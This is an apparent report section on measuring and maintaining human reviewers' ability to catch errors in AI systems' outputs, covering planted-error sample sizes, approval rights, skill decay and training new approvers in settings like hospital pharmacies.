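If a reviewer's true hit rate is about h, the number of planted errors needed to estimate it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

```
n = 1.96² · h · (1 − h) / m²
```

If a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points requires 62 planted errors, and estimating it to within 5 points requires 246. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, with errors planted in 2% of them, sees one planted error a day, so the less precise estimate takes about three months.

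To estimate a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within 3 points, the organisation needs around 200 correct proposals. These are plentiful, but someone has to confirm that they are correct, ideally an expert who has not seen the reviewer's decisions.

Small tests can easily misjudge individuals. Suppose a hospital wants to keep reviewers who catch 80% of errors, remove those who catch 60%, and set the pass mark at 70%:

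| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that the 80% reviewer fails | Chance that the 60% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 25% |
| 60 | 42 | 2% | 7% |

If each reviewer were tested on 20 planted errors, a quarter of the weaker reviewers would keep their approval rights. The hospital can assess a whole team sooner than it can assess each member. Ten reviewers who each see 20 planted errors provide 200 results, which is enough to estimate the average share of errors the team catches to within about 6 percentage points, but not to identify the weaker reviewers.

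### Renewing and withdrawing approval rights

An organisation can use these results to decide who may approve what. NIST suggests setting proficiency standards for overseers but does not specify them. An organisation could use the earlier gain formula to do so. In the invented example, review reduced losses only if the hit rate was more than 1.9 times the false-alarm rate. If the standard were based only on the hit rate, reviewers could keep their approval rights by rejecting everything.

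Approval rights should be limited to particular types of question. A pharmacist might catch 85% of planted errors in adult doses but 45% in children's doses, perhaps because she rarely sees them. The hospital could let her keep approving adult doses and send children's doses to a colleague until she has trained and passed a new test. It should also retest reviewers who return from a long absence.

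A single poor result is a better reason to help a reviewer than to punish one. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may look only for planted errors, or warn each other about those errors. In an opinion article for Business Today, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India recommends using data on reviewers to identify where they need support, training or authority. If reviewers still fail after training, the organisation has to withdraw their right to approve, because otherwise the test has no effect on who approves decisions.

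### Losing skill through lack of practice

A reviewer who is competent to judge an AI system's work this year may not be in five years. The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by doing the work themselves, and that the system takes this practice away. In its example, a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, without writing any, could eventually stop noticing a strategic omission. On this view, oversight can get worse as the system improves, because people hand over more of the work.

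The argument is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and does not measure how quickly reviewers lose skill. Some of the lost skill may also not matter. A pharmacist who has become slow at calculating doses by hand could still recognise a dangerous dose.

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are losing skill by having them judge a sample of cases without AI before it introduces a system, and again every six months. A fall in accuracy would be a warning but would not prove that the AI caused it, because the later cases may be harder, the reviewers may be busier, or the best reviewers may have left. Comparing the reviewers with colleagues who did not use the system over the same period would rule out some of these explanations. Randomly assigning some reviewers to keep practising without AI would rule out more.

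The World Economic Forum article recommends regularly working without the system, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot. Reviewers could also record their own answer before they see the AI's. Several of the MIT Solve evaluators suggested this in interviews as a way to think more critically. It would also give reviewers practice and leave a record of how well they do unaided. It takes more time, so an organisation might require it for only one case in ten.

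Neither method replaces planted errors, since the earlier brain-scan readings without AI did not reveal which readers a false AI mark would mislead.

### Training the next approvers

Experienced credit analysts and claims specialists learned their judgment by doing junior work, making mistakes and being corrected. As the Business Today article points out, organisations often automate this junior work first, which removes the training that produced the people they now need as reviewers.

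The shortage may take years to appear. Suppose a hospital has ten pharmacists who can approve changes to prescribing software. One retires each year, and a new one needs six years of practice. If the hospital stops training people now, it will still have five approvers after five years. If it resumes training then, the last of the five will retire a year before the first trainee is ready. The hospital could hire from elsewhere, unless other hospitals had also stopped training.

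The Business Today article proposes rotating trainees through hands-on work, having them review cases alongside the AI, and building libraries of cases with planted errors for safe practice. With such a library, trainees could see 200 examples of rare mistakes in a month, each followed by an explanation, when they might otherwise see a few a year. But a library is less likely to teach them what the file leaves out, such as which wards tend to record patients' weights incorrectly, so they would still need to do some of the ordinary work.

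A trainee doing that work is slower than the AI and may be less accurate. The hospital can limit the harm by having trainees decide first and an experienced pharmacist, who also sees the AI's answer, make the final decision. It would have to count the pharmacist's time as a training expense, because the arrangement will look wasteful compared with the cost of letting the AI do the job.

Good candidates may also avoid the role. The KPMG partner writes that people often think reviewing does little for a career, and recommends credentials and a path into senior jobs in risk, product or AI governance. Employers could make the credential worth more by basing it on how well trainees catch planted errors. A trainee's signature would count as approval only after they passed the same test as everyone else.
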